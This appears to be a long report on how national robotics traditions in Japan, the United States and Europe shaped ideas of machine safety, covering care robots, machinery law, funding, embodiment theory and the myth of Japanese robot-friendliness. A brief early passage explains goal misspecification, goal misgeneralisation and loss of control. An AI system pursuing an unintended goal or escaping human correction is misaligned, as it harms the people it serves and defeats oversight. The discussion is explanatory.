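# How national robotics traditions shaped ideas of machine safety in Japan, the United States and Europe

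## What counts as machine safety, and what is a national robotics tradition?

Machine safety is the effort to keep machines from harming people. In an ordinary factory it means guards, fences and stop buttons. The term has become broader with robots, because some of them now work beside people, talk to them or choose their own actions. Researchers in Japan, the United States and Europe built different kinds of robot, for different funders and under different laws, and they came to mean different things by "safe".

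### One robot and three kinds of harm

In February 2015 the Japanese research institute RIKEN and Sumitomo Riko presented ROBEAR, an experimental robot that could lift a patient from a bed into a wheelchair. Care workers make that lift about forty times a day, according to RIKEN's *The strong robot with the gentle touch* (2015), and it is a major cause of their back pain. No care facility was using such a robot at the time, and RIKEN closed the centre that developed ROBEAR at the end of March. Other laboratories continued to work on care robots. Reuters' *AI robots may hold key to nursing Japan's ageing population* (2025) described AIREC, a 150-kilogram humanoid at Waseda University in Tokyo, rolling a man onto his side, as carers do to change a diaper or prevent bedsores.

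Suppose a family buys a descendant of these machines for an elderly woman who lives alone. It could drop her, pinch her arm or topple onto her. When mechanical engineers talk about safety, they usually mean protection from this kind of injury by contact. They distinguish between hazard and risk, which ordinary speech mixes up. A hazard is a possible source of harm, such as the robot's weight or a closing joint. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. If a robot dropped someone once in every 100,000 lifts (an invented figure), one robot doing a care worker's forty lifts a day would drop somebody about once in seven years, while a thousand such robots would drop somebody every two and a half days. The hazard in both cases is a person held above the floor, but a thousand robots can be expected to injure more people. Even within Europe, the distinction isn't always reflected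 in the vocabulary, since French speakers use *risque* for both ideas, as the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) notes in its dictionary of terms.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) on machinery requires manufacturers to deal with hazards in a fixed order. They must first design the hazard out, or reduce the risk if they cannot. They must then add protective devices against whatever remains, and finally warn users and specify training. These rules become mandatory on 20 January 2027, according to Pilz (2023), a maker of safety equipment.

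ROBEAR illustrates what designing a hazard out involves. Its builders cut the weight to 140 kilograms, from the previous model's 230, and gave the joints a very low gear ratio so that a push on the arm can turn the motor. The motor inertia that a person feels when pushing the arm grows with the square of the gear ratio. It is ten thousand times the motor's own inertia at a ratio of 100 to 1, but only a hundred times at 10 to 1. (These ratios are illustrative; RIKEN gives none.) An arm with low gearing therefore yields when it meets a frail shoulder. Touch sensors also help. *Realization and Safety Measures of Patient Transfer by Nursing-Care Assistant Robot RIBA* (Mukai, Hirano and colleagues, 2011) describes their use on RIBA, an earlier robot in the same line, both for feedback during the lift and to detect instructions.

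Suppose the robot never bruises her, but she talks to it, comes to rely on it and, over a winter, stops phoning her daughter. This is harm through a relationship, which a force gauge can't measure. It includes emotional dependence, withdrawal from other people and the distress that may follow when a company takes the machine away.

The robot's body also matters. Embodiment means having a physical body that acts in the world; the word also refers to the thesis that intelligence depends on having one. An MIT Media Lab article, *Designing Social Robots for Older Adults*, describes a six-week home study of a weight-loss coach. People who used a physical robot coach stayed more engaged and reported more trust and a stronger emotional bond than people who used a computer version. Whether a stronger bond is good depends on its effects. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues,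 2026) reports mixed evidence on chatbots sold as companions. Some studies associate heavy use with loneliness and dependence, while others find reduced loneliness or no measurable effect.

Safety rules only partly address people's attachment to robots. The European Union requires manufacturers to deal with psychological stress from interacting with a machine, but attachment may be a problem because, unlike stress, it isn't unpleasant. The international standard for home helpers, ISO 13482, was written by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2014) for personal care robots, meaning non-medical robots that help, carry or serve people in daily life. ISO is now revising it. Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher in South Korea, objects in IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) that the revision covers hazards and use scenarios but sets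 no limits or test methods for the harder parts of people and robots working together.

A robot could also handle the woman gently and leave her friendships alone, but still do the wrong thing because it acts on a goal that nobody intended. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways this happens. One is goal misspecification, in which the developer gives the system an imperfect stand-in for the real goal. If the maker scores the robot by how many mornings the woman is out of bed by eight, it will lift her even when she has a fever and wants to sleep. The other is goal misgeneralisation, in which the system learns a goal that fitted its training but fails elsewhere. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old spot. A lifting robot with that flaw would lower the woman to where the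 wheelchair used to stand.

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals and respect the limits that people intend. The definition that Bengio and colleagues use does not specify whose intentions count, and the woman, her daughter, the care company and the manufacturer may each intend something different.

The worry grows with autonomy, a machine's ability to choose its actions without step-by-step human instruction. Roboticists treat autonomy as a matter of degree. ISO's vocabulary of robotics (2021) defines a robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy" that moves itself, handles things or positions them. Writers on AI risk also use the word for *human* autonomy, a person's ability to run her own life, which a lifting robot might restore or weaken.

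A machine with a wrong goal is only a nuisance as long as somebody can correct it. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. Experts disagree widely about how likely that is, and a single robot in a bedroom, with a carer ready to switch it off, is far from it. The European machinery regulation nevertheless requires that people be able "at all times" to correct machines whose behaviour evolves through learning, in order to keep those machines safe. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can also lose control without any machine gaining it, since disruption alone may be enough. In a town where the human carers have left the trade, for example, switching off faulty robots might leave nobody to help people out of bed.

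These kinds of harm can overlap. A fall beside a missing wheelchair starts as a wrong goal and ends as an injury by contact. Reducing one kind of harm can also increase another. The simplest way to keep a robot correctable is to let anybody cut its power, but cutting the power while the robot is lifting someone might drop them. European law therefore requires an emergency stop that creates no additional risks. The distinction is still useful because a mechanical engineer, a nurse and an AI researcher can each put safety first while having different accidents in mind.

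### What a tradition consists of

A national robotics tradition consists of the funders, laboratories, industries, laws and public stories that shaped robot research in one country or region over decades. These parts are easiest to see by looking at one machine, such as AIREC.

Shigeki Sugano, who leads the AIREC project, was a student and then a colleague of Professor Kato, according to Waseda University's history of its robots. In 2007 Sugano's team introduced TWENDY-ONE, a humanoid with soft, sensitive hands for helping elderly people, so AIREC continues work passed down within one laboratory. A government programme for disruptive innovation on difficult social problems funds the project, according to ABS-CBN's *Aging Japan turns to AI robots to care for older people*. Industrial policy underlies the programme, as the Japanese economy ministry had earlier declared robotics one of seven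 key industries, Rathmann (2013) reports in *Cultural difference in Robotics*. Japan's laws also restrict immigration, which directly affects how many carers there are to hire. Stories are part of the tradition too, and writers on Japan seldom leave out Astro Boy, the comic-book robot with a soul.

Robotics traditions don't divide neatly by country. *The CARESSES EU-Japan project* (Bruno, Chong and colleagues, 2017) describes an effort to make assistive robots competent in the cultures of the people they assist. The nine institutions involved were in Italy, Sweden, France, Britain and Japan, and the French one was the Paris arm of SoftBank, a Japanese company. It would be hard to say which country's tradition a robot from that project belongs to. Europe is also several countries, and generalising from one of them is risky. Rathmann compares Japan with Germany and uses Germany to represent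 the whole West, including the United States, which removes by definition any difference between Americans and Europeans.

### Where Britain belongs

In robotics, Britain belongs with Europe, though less neatly since it left the European Union. BSI, the British standards body, publishes the care-robot standard as *BS EN ISO 13482*, and the letters EN mark it as an adopted European standard. Three of the nine CARESSES institutions were British. The European Robotics Forum met in Edinburgh in 2017, and Capurro's survey *The Quest for Roboethics* (2011, with later updates) lists three workshops there on ethical, legal and economic issues. But the new EU machinery regulation does not govern the market in Great Britain, and Loughborough University's *Clearer rules needed to keep home care robots safe, ethical and effective* describes a 2025 report calling for the British government to introduce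 tailored rules on care robots in the home.

In alignment Britain belongs with the United States. World leaders commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* at a summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in 2023, and the UK AI Security Institute supplies part of its secretariat. When Bengio and colleagues name the early figures who worried about losing control of machines, they list the British mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good beside the American Norbert Wiener. (Bengio works in Montréal, and a Canadian institute supplies the rest of the secretariat, so "British and American" is a slightly loose label too.)

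Britain counts as European when the subject is robots and as part of an Anglo-American group when it is alignment. If a single national attitude to machines determined what people worry about, we would expect Britain to fall in the same group both times. The split suggests looking at who works with whom in a given field before looking at national character, though a single country is only weak evidence.

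### How to tell whether a tradition shaped safety priorities

Cultural explanations are easy to offer in this field. Rathmann attributes the popular contrast between Japanese affection for robots and Western fear of them to Shinto, Christianity, Astro Boy and *The Terminator*. The same paper also mentions a shortage of care staff, low immigration, ministry support, and German engineers who put function before looks and have good reason not to compete where Japan leads. Any of these factors might explain the contrast, and the paper does not separate their effects. Capurro considered the comparative ethics of robots "still in its infancy".

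Three tests help, and the comparisons in the rest of the report use them throughout.

If national traditions shape robotics, different countries should answer the same problem differently. Comparing a Japanese care robot with an American military drone reveals little about either country, because the two do different jobs. A fair comparison needs robots that do the same job, such as lifting a patient or sharing a bench with a factory worker. Even then, the differences may be small. *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (2026) compared views of care robots in the United States, Mexico and Chile and found differences that were "relatively limited". One was about fairness, which made participants in the United States think of biased algorithms and data, while those in Mexico and Chile thought of who could afford a robot. Culture could explain that difference, but income would explain it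 at least as well.

The difference should also appear in documents and designs, such as laws, standards, funding calls, force limits and gearboxes, because these commit people in a way that essays on national character do not. Stories are a poor guide even to which robots people will use. *Global AI Ethics* (2019) links the ready acceptance of some robots in Japan to characters such as Astro Boy, but also reports that most Japanese families are rather unwilling to have robots care for elderly relatives.

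Finally, the cultural explanation should fit better than its rivals. Because law and funding are already part of a tradition, the aim is to find out which part shaped ideas of safety, and whether habits and stories explain anything that incentives don't. The best evidence that they do would be a priority that outlasts the incentive that first produced it. Four rival explanations recur, and each leads to a prediction that could prove false.

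- Liability law: if fear of lawsuits explains caution, designs should change when the rules change, and foreign firms selling under the same rules should be just as cautious.
- Labour supply: care robots should attract money wherever carers are scarce and few migrants arrive, whatever the local religion. Japan fits well. Its whole post-war baby-boom generation had turned 75 by the end of 2024, as Tuoi Tre News' *AI robots may hold key to nursing Japan's ageing population* notes, and Sugano himself justifies AIREC by ageing and falling births.
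- Military funding: if defence money explains an interest in autonomy, American laboratories without it should show less interest, and European laboratories with it should show more. The evidence here is lopsided, because the European machinery regulation excludes machines built specially for military purposes, and ISO excludes military robots from ISO 13482. Civilian safety documents will make any country look more peaceful than its research budget.
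- Export markets: a Japanese maker that sells in Germany has to meet European law, so its exported robots should resemble German ones. Any national preference would show more clearly in the machines it sells only at home.

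## What robots did Japan, the United States and Europe set out to build?

Japan's robot industry grew out of an American invention. George Devol filed the first patent on an industrial robot in 1954, and in 1968 Kawasaki Heavy Industries signed a technical agreement with Unimation, the American company that sold the machines. The three traditions then diverged, largely according to who funded the work and what they wanted robots to do.

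### Japan: factory arms first, humanoids second

Companies provided most of the money for robotics in Japan, while national projects led in the United States and Europe. More than 250 Japanese firms were making robots or robot parts in 1985, according to Komatsu's *Research and Development Trends in Robot Technology* (2004), a review for a government institute. They sold mainly to car and electronics factories, which wanted arms that stood in one place and repeated a taught movement. Japan's robot output in the 1990s was worth about ¥500 billion a year. Home robots, which feature in so much of the writing about Japan, brought in about ¥5 billion a year even after Sony's robot dog AIBO became popular.

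Humanoids came out of universities and one car maker. Professor Kato's laboratory at Waseda University completed WABOT-1 in 1973, and Komatsu lists it as the first humanoid able to walk on two legs. It walked statically, keeping its centre of gravity above the sole of a supporting foot throughout each step. In principle, such a robot can stop at any moment without falling. Honda's P2, presented in 1996, walked dynamically, as people do. In dynamic walking, the centre of gravity moves beyond the supporting foot, and the next step prevents a fall. This is faster, but it rules out the simplest safety measure, stopping at any moment, because a robot that loses power in mid-stride falls over.

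A larger robot falls harder. P2 stood 1.8 metres tall and weighed 210 kilograms, while its successor ASIMO, introduced in 2000, stood 1.2 metres and weighed 43 kilograms. The energy released when a robot topples is its mass times gravitational acceleration times the height its centre of gravity drops. Assuming the centre of gravity is halfway up both robots, P2 releases about 1,850 joules and ASIMO about 250. Komatsu attributes the smaller size to lighter materials, better motors and smaller electronics.

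ASIMO, Japan's best-known friendly robot, was still so heavy that Honda could not rule out it knocking somebody over if, for example, a child suddenly hugged it, according to Japan Today's *Honda revives robotics ambitions after ASIMO*. Honda therefore found it hard to imagine a larger business for the robot, and retired it in 2022 partly for this reason. A German engineer would have recognised the same risk of injury by contact.

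The Japanese state played a smaller part in this work than the fame of the country's humanoids suggests. The ministry-funded Humanoid Robotics Project ran from 1998 to 2002 on ¥5 billion, by Komatsu's figures, or ¥1 billion a year. An earlier project on advanced robot technology received ¥18 billion over eight years, and one on micromachines, such as tiny robots for inspecting pipes, received ¥25 billion over ten. Each had more than twice the humanoid project's annual funding. The humanoid funding went to a walking platform, a motion simulator, a remote-control cockpit and hands. HRP-2, a robot from the same line of work, later became a cultural symbol. Komatsu complained that the national projects developed components without deciding what finished machine they were for, and that university researchers put little effort into field trials.

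Care for old people became the official purpose more gradually. Komatsu recommended it in 2004, and the cabinet's economic headquarters put it near the front of its *New Robot Strategy* (2015), alongside factories, farming and disaster response. By then, a quarter of the population was over 65, and the number of people of working age had fallen below 80 million. This supports the labour-supply explanation, at least for what officials said they wanted, though customers still bought mostly factory arms.

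### The United States: machines for places people avoid

In Komatsu's chronology, robot research in the United States started in 1947 with arms for nuclear facilities. An operator behind a wall moved one arm, and another arm in the radioactive room copied it. Many later American programmes also sent machines to places that were dangerous for people, including space, the sea floor and the battlefield. Remote control works badly in such places. A radio signal takes between three and twenty-two minutes to reach Mars, so nobody on Earth can steer a rover round a rock in time, and an enemy can strand a military robot by jamming its radio link. These limits gave engineers a practical reason to want autonomy long before anyone worried about its consequences.

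The Pentagon's research agency, now called DARPA, paid for the best-known early attempt. Between 1966 and 1972, the Stanford Research Institute in California built Shakey, a wheeled robot with a camera that found its way between rooms and pushed blocks. In a fixed cycle, Shakey turned its view of the room into a list of facts, such as which block was in which room. A planning program called STRIPS then searched for a sequence of actions that would lead from those facts to a stated goal, and the motors carried out the plan. STRIPS accepted any sequence that reached the goal, and it did not consider anything the programmers had left out of the robot's description of the room, such as a vase in the way.

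DARPA later turned to competitions, which reward a result and leave the method open. In 2004 it offered a prize for a driverless vehicle that could cross the Mojave Desert, but no entrant finished. In 2005 five vehicles finished, with Stanford University's in first place. Another contest, from 2012 to 2015, asked robots to do the kind of emergency work that the Fukushima nuclear accident had made urgent, such as opening doors and turning valves. Robots often fell over in the finals, but nobody was close enough to be hit. The rules rewarded finishing the course, so teams had little reason to work on the problem that troubled Honda.

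The United States funded these contests, but teams from other countries also competed. SCHAFT, a company that grew out of the University of Tokyo, came first in the 2013 trials, and a South Korean team won the finals. Google bought SCHAFT and several other robot companies, which the Japanese government noted with some alarm in its *New Robot Strategy*. American civilian funding was modest compared with these ambitions. The National Robotics Initiative, which the US government launched in 2011, supplied tens of millions of dollars a year for basic research.

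### Europe: factory arms and shared projects

European industry looked more like Japan's than America's. ASEA in Sweden, now part of ABB, and KUKA in Germany both introduced electric factory arms in the early 1970s, and they too sold mostly to car makers.

Public research took a different form, because the European Union usually funds groups of institutions from several countries, and such a group needs something all its members can use. The RobotCub project, which began in 2004, produced iCub, a humanoid the size of a small child that came to be based at the Italian Institute of Technology in Genoa. The designers published the plans so that other laboratories could build copies. They built iCub to study how a mind develops through reaching, grasping and looking, not for care work or entertainment.

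The larger European programme was more commercial. SPARC, launched in 2014, combined about €700 million from the European Commission with a planned €2.1 billion from companies and research bodies to develop robots for factories, farms, hospitals, transport and homes. Its list of uses overlaps heavily with Japan's 2015 list, and neither the Commission nor the Japanese government made companionship central.

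The Japan Robot Association compared the three regions in 2000, and Komatsu reproduces its scores for fifteen technologies. Japan and Europe each counted as competitive in four, and the United States in eleven. Japan's four were legs, wheels, sensors and machine vision, and the United States was also competitive in all of these except wheels. An industry body that hopes for public money has a reason to stress national weakness, so the exact scores deserve some doubt. Still, they don't show that Japan had a unique command of humanoid bodies.

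### Does intelligence need a body?

A preference for humanoid robots is easily confused with the thesis that intelligence depends on having a body. Three influential versions of that thesis came from Massachusetts, Zurich and Osaka, with Osaka's appearing last.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wanted to fix a weakness of machines like Shakey. A robot that models the room, plans from the model and only then moves is acting on old information, so its plan fails if somebody shifts a block in the meantime. In 1986, Brooks published a design that replaced the central model with layers of simple behaviours, each with its own connection from sensors to motors.

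The lowest layer moves the robot away from anything close. Another makes it wander, and one above that selects a distant spot and steers the robot there. A higher layer can briefly override a lower one, but the lower one keeps running, so a robot whose exploring layer fails will still avoid people. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), Brooks argued that a robot can look at the world whenever it has to, so it doesn't need a detailed copy of it. His six-legged robot Genghis walked over rough ground without a map.

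This design is attractive for safety because the reflex that prevents a collision doesn't depend on a correct plan. But no single part of the robot contains its goal. To predict what the robot will do, an engineer has to work out how all the layers interact, and every added layer makes that harder.

Products based on Brooks's idea also sold well. He co-founded iRobot, which made the Roomba vacuum cleaner. Komatsu's survey of the 2003 market describes the Roomba as a 2.7-kilogram disc that moved at random, had a touch sensor and cost about $200. A Swedish rival that detected obstacles cost €1,500. The Roomba was light enough to bump into furniture without doing much damage. iRobot also applied Brooks's theory of the body to the bomb-disposal robots it made for the American military.

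Rolf Pfeifer's laboratory at the University of Zurich built robots to explain intelligence through the body. Pfeifer argued that a body's shape and materials do part of the work that people usually credit to the brain. In one demonstration, the laboratory put small wheeled robots called Didabots in an arena scattered with polystyrene cubes. Each robot had a single rule, to turn away from whatever its sensors detected. Its two active sensors pointed left and right, so it did not detect a cube directly ahead and pushed it along until another cube came up at one side. The robot then turned away, leaving the first cube next to the second.

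After a while most of the cubes stood in a few heaps. Anyone watching would have thought the robots were tidying up, although their program contained nothing about cubes or heaps. With a sensor facing forwards, the same program would have made the robots avoid the cubes. A safety inspector therefore can't rely on reading the software alone, because moving a sensor by a few centimetres can change what the machine does.

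Minoru Asada and colleagues at Osaka University set out their programme, cognitive developmental robotics, in 2001. They built robots to test theories of how human infants learn. If a theory is right, a robot that starts with the same few abilities as an infant should learn the same thing.

In one experiment, a robot with an artificial vocal tract had to learn vowels. It could not simply copy an adult, because its "a" sounded different from an adult's. Instead, it babbled at random. When a sound resembled a vowel, a human caregiver answered with the adult version, and the robot linked the shape of its own vocal tract to the sound it heard back. The body mattered here because it let the robot babble and gave the caregiver a reason to respond.

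The projects most similar to Asada's were outside Japan. The iCub researchers also built a child-sized robot to study development, and Brooks's group at MIT had begun building a humanoid torso called Cog in 1993, partly because they argued that a humanlike mind needs a humanlike body and human company. Honda, by contrast, gave ASIMO legs so that it could move around places designed for people. On this evidence, researchers in several countries shared the theory of embodiment, and nationality predicts rather little about who held it. Japan stands out more for the number of companies willing to build humanoid robots.

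The thesis has always had critics. The cognitive scientist David Kirsh replied to Brooks in *Today the Earwig, Tomorrow Man?* (1991) that much of what people do requires concepts and cannot be a direct response to what is in front of them. A care robot faces the same difficulty when it must remember tomorrow's hospital appointment, because nothing in the bedroom displays it. Large language models also challenge the strong form of the thesis, because they learned from text to write, summarise and translate. Defenders of embodiment can answer that handling a frail person is a different skill from describing how to do it.

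That answer is now government policy in Japan. In *ＡＩロボティクス戦略* (2026), the country's AI robotics strategy, a council of ministries argues that language models alone cannot manage a physical task from perception through to action. It hopes to achieve this with models that connect images, language and movement, and with machines that collect data while they work. Unlike Brooks, who wanted a body so that a robot could do without a model of the world, the ministries want millions of robots in order to train better models.

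### Ten million robots by 2040

Japanese companies still dominate the industrial robot market, which began with Unimation, but they have a much smaller share of the market for robots that do other kinds of work. The economy ministry gave these shares of the 2022 world market in *AIロボティクス戦略検討会議 第１回事務局資料* (2026), its slides for the panel that drafted the strategy.

| Companies from | Industrial robots (¥0.8 trillion) | Service robots, including drones (¥2.8 trillion) |
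|---|---|---|
| Japan | 65.9% | 11.7% |
| United States | 0.5% | 35.5% |
| Europe | 16.1% | 15.2% |
| China | 15.1% | 33.3% |
| Others | 2.4% | 4.3% |

When the two markets are weighted by size, Chinese companies lead slightly with about 29%, against 28% for American, 24% for Japanese and 15% for European companies. Company nationality is an imprecise measure, though. For example, the Chinese appliance maker Midea has controlled the German robot-arm maker KUKA since 2017.

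Japan's ministries aim to have about 10 million AI robots at work in the country by 2040. Their strategy covers "multi-purpose robots", which can have two legs, four legs or wheels, and excludes self-driving cars and drones. The robots are meant to start with inspection, carrying, cleaning and loading, much of which needs no legs, and to take on fine work with fingers after about 2030. Some press reports have described all 10 million as humanoids, which the strategy does not support. That reading is also implausible because manufacturers shipped only around 15,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025, and at that rate 10 million would take more than 650 years.

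Even the broader target would be hard to reach. *Japan Eyes Deploying 350,000 AI Robots by 2030* (2026) reports that a draft government plan from December calls for 350,000 AI robots by 2030. If that figure and the broader target count the same machines, the number would have to grow by about 40% a year for the ten years after 2030. The ministries concede that their 2015 and 2019 robot strategies produced trials but too little demand to keep a production line busy. They now want public agencies to act as early customers, much as Komatsu proposed in 2004.

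The target covers eighteen fields, including nursing care, shipbuilding, farming, policing and defence. The home is not on the list, although the ministries hope that robots will spread to housework later. Japanese policy centres on jobs that employers cannot fill rather than on companion robots.

Honda's return to robotics fits the same pattern. In May 2026 it exhibited a four-fingered robot hand that can turn a screw 1.6 millimetres across and lift five kilograms with its fingertips, according to Japan Today. Honda plans to sell the hand to manufacturers in the early 2030s. Unlike ASIMO, which interacted with the public, the hand will start out in Honda's own factory in Saitama, where the company will test it by having it sort parts.

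### Chinese hardware and the American import ban

Although this report compares Japan, the United States and Europe, by 2026 China was too important in robotics to leave out. According to the *New Robot Strategy*, Chinese factories installed about 4,000 industrial robots in 2005 and 37,000 in 2013, more than Japanese factories installed that year. China's lead is far larger in humanoids, where it has roughly 85% of the world market, according to Japan Today's *U.S. bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security*. The Chinese companies Unitree and AGIBOT each shipped more than 5,000 humanoids in 2025, while their American competitors Tesla and Figure AI each shipped a few hundred at most.

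Companies outside China have started to build on Chinese-made robot bodies. The Japanese start-up Donut Robotics develops the AI for its humanoid Cinnamon 2, but a manufacturer in China produces the hardware and Donut assembles it in Japan, according to News On Japan's *Japan Bets on Physical AI*. The American chip company Nvidia based a reference design for humanoids on a Unitree body. Japan is also trying to develop the software domestically. The Manila Times (2026) cites reports that the government will provide up to ¥1 trillion over five years for an AI model from Noetra, a consortium that includes SoftBank and Sony.

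On 28 July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio equipment, responded by adding foreign-made advanced robots to its list of security threats, according to Steptoe's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List*. Most electronic devices need the FCC's authorisation before anyone may import or sell them in the United States, and devices on the list cannot get it. Models that already had authorisation may stay on sale.

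The rule applies to every foreign country. It covers mobile, networked robots that weigh more than 4.4 pounds (two kilograms) and navigate at least partly by themselves, according to Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026). A robot that an American company designs but assembles abroad counts as foreign. A robot assembled in the United States generally counts as foreign too if domestic parts make up less than a set share of its cost, usually 65%. Fixed industrial robots and medical devices are exempt. Japanese factory arms can therefore still enter the country, but a new Japanese humanoid can enter only if its maker obtains an exemption. *Covered List Roundup*, a law firm's bulletin, reports that this requires a plan to move production to the United States and that the ban was still in force in late October.

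The FCC justifies the ban by citing fragile supply chains and the risk that hackers could use robots to attack critical infrastructure. Neither Honda nor the iCub researchers had this kind of safety in mind, and a maker cannot address these concerns by giving the robot softer joints or a lower weight. Military and trade policy matter more here than liability law or stories about robots, although the exemption for industrial arms suggests that American factories' need for foreign machines also mattered.

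The summary of the Japanese government's strategy, *ＡＩロボティクス戦略 概要* (2026), sets the goal of making Japan a "third pole" beside the United States and China, with more than 30% of the world market by 2040. Europe is not one of the three. Grouping Japan, the United States and Europe still makes sense for a history of safety ideas, because their institutions wrote most of the rules and theories that engineers use. The grouping is a poorer guide to the robots that people will meet, because designers in China set the weight, gearing and joint limits of most of the humanoids shipped in 2025.

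## Is Japan's friendliness towards robots an old tradition?

Many writers trace Japan's humanoids and robot pets to a friendliness towards objects that is much older than robotics. In their view, Shinto and Buddhism taught people in Japan to see a spirit in everything, whereas Westerners inherited stories about artificial beings that turn on their makers. If they are right, we would expect Japanese engineers to worry about whether people and robots get along, and Western engineers about whether people stay in control. Historians reply that much of this tradition is recent, and that Japanese companies, ministries and engineers had reasons to present it as old.

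### The case for an old tradition

In Shinto, Japan's indigenous religion, gods or spirits called *kami* may inhabit a mountain, a tree or the sun. Scholars call the belief that things have spirits animism, and Naho Kitano's *‘Rinri’* (2006) applies the idea to tools. In pre-modern Japan, people often marked a tool with its owner's name and the date of first use, when its life as a spirit was thought to begin. Some people still take broken tools to a temple or shrine for a ritual burning, or visit a shrine at New Year to pray that their car will have no accidents. In December 2005 the robot company Tmsuk took its humanoid Kiyomori to the Munakata Taisha shrine to pray for robot safety and the industry's success.

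Kitano combined this with an argument about ethics. *Rinri*, the Japanese word for ethics, originally meant the reasonable way to keep order and harmony among people. It concerns a person's place in a set of relationships more than individual conscience. On this view, a robot that serves one owner for years acquires a spirit bound up with that owner, and so a place in those relationships. The owner treats it properly and people expect it to behave well in return, without anyone first having to decide what a robot is.

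Kitano worked on several government robot projects and rarely had occasion to discuss ethics. She did not see this as a fault, because she thought that expecting robots to be safe and harmonious encouraged engineers to improve them. A safety inspector might disagree, since people who expect a machine to be safe have less reason to check that it is.

The Buddhist version of the argument usually starts with Masahiro Mori, a pioneer of Japanese robotics. In *The Buddha in the Robot* (1981), he wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature, which in many Buddhist schools is the capacity for enlightenment. Abroad he is better known for a 1970 essay on the "uncanny valley", where he proposed that people like a robot more as it comes to look more human, until it is almost convincing. Liking then drops steeply, as when somebody shakes a lifelike artificial hand and finds it cold. Mori advised designers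 to stop short of that drop. He evidently expected people in Japan to recoil from some robots, even if robots have the Buddha-nature, and he treated friendliness as something engineers had to produce.

The best-known evidence comes from popular culture. Astro Boy, the robot that the cartoonist Osamu Tezuka introduced in 1951, has superhuman strength, a child's looks and a conscience. Early Western stories were darker. In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), a scientist abandons the creature he has made, and it takes revenge. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot" (from the Czech *robota*, forced labour), ends with manufactured workers killing nearly all of humanity.

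Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, connected that plot with slavery in a 2018 essay, *Why Westerners fear robots and the Japanese do not*. He suggested that societies that had enslaved people on an industrial scale lived in fear of revolt and may have transferred that fear to machines. Oxford Political Review's *Robot Dialectics* (2019) argues similarly that the West habitually defines "man" by an opposite, which used to be women or black people and is now the machine.

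Frédéric Kaplan, a researcher at Sony's laboratory in Paris, had offered a different reason in *Who Is Afraid of the Humanoid?* (2004). Westerners often explain themselves by comparison with machines, as when they call the heart a pump, so each machine that does something human seems to reduce what is special about people. Kaplan thought that machines threatened people's understanding of themselves less in Japan, but he called his article a "preliminary exploration". The scholar of religion Robert Geraci went further in 2006 and argued that robots share in the sacredness of a world full of *kami*, which makes them natural partners for people.

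Parts of this case are weak. Joi Ito calls Shinto Japan's official national religion, but Japan has had no official religion since the 1940s. The slavery argument fits the United States better than Čapek's Prague, where forced labour had meant serfdom. Western stories also include many likeable robots, such as R2-D2, which Ito himself mentions. Geraci's *Robots and the Sacred in Science and Science Fiction* describes the typical reaction to intelligent machines in fiction as both fear and allure.

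### Japanese robots before Astro Boy

The historian Kenji Ito studied the science fiction and comics that Japanese children read before Tezuka. In *Vor Astro Boy* (2010), he writes that robots in the pre-war stories differed little from those in Čapek's play or Fritz Lang's film *Metropolis*. In a 1939 novel by Juza Unno, a Russian scientist builds a robot called Mister F. that looks like a Japanese boy, brings it to Japan, and has it take the boy's place and carry out secret operations. Mister F. has no personality, does what the enemy wants, and runs wild when it breaks.

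Other characters were less sinister. Unno's Princess Olga, from 1940, has an electric brain and is an excellent laboratory assistant but cannot form friendships. Tankuro, a comic hero of the mid-1930s, is a black iron ball with a samurai's topknot who pulls swords and propellers out of holes in his body.

Robots in advertisements were friendlier still. Caetano da Rosa and Pauer (2010), in *Roboter als Zukunftsboten*, describe a cheerful robot walking to work with a fountain pen in a 1929 advertisement, and another that kills household pests. They also note that when a Tokyo theatre staged *R.U.R.* in 1924, the translator rendered "robot" as *jinzō ningen*, "artificial human", which dropped the reference to forced labour. The two accounts are compatible, since advertisers had reason to present robots as helpful even if writers of spy stories used them as villains.

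The friendly image is thus older than Astro Boy, but that doesn't make it ancient or purely Japanese. Caetano da Rosa and Pauer think the robot in the pen advertisement was modelled on Televox, a machine from the American company Westinghouse. They attribute some of the period's optimism to Japanese intellectuals who had read Marx and admired Soviet faith in technology.

Astro Boy dates from after 1945. His Japanese name means "Mighty Atom", and he runs on an atomic engine. Kenji Ito argues that defeat, and the atomic bomb in particular, convinced many people in occupied Japan that science could do anything, which made a thinking robot with good morals seem believable. In a remark that Joi Ito quotes, Tezuka later gave a different explanation, attributing Japan's quiet acceptance of robots to a worldview in which people, insects and rocks are all one.

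The *karakuri* doll, a mechanical figure from the Edo period (1600–1867), is also a much older candidate for the ancestor of Japan's robots, but its connection with them is more recent. Selma Šabanović writes in *Inventing Japan's 'robotics culture'* that the dolls had fallen into relative obscurity and resurfaced in the 1960s as an answer to the charge that Japan's technology depended on foreign inventions. The charge had some basis, since Kawasaki signed its agreement with Unimation in the same decade.

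Šabanović calls such links invented traditions, the historian Eric Hobsbawm's term for recent practices or ideas that people present as age-old. Kovacic (2018), in *The making of national robot history in Japan*, examines how companies and government agencies create these traditions. The companies and agencies give robots a "lineage", partly by connecting them with *monozukuri*, a word for manufacturing that suggests craftsmanship.

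In *日本人とロボット* ("The Japanese and Robots"), the philosopher Makoto Kureha (2021) traces the animist explanation to a lecture that the anthropologist Tadao Umesao gave in 1973 at an international design conference in Kyoto. Umesao argued that the gods had moved from the countryside into buildings, machines and tools, and cited the New Year decorations that people put on their cars as evidence. Japanese factories were already using robots when he gave the lecture, and the word "techno-animism" came ten years later.

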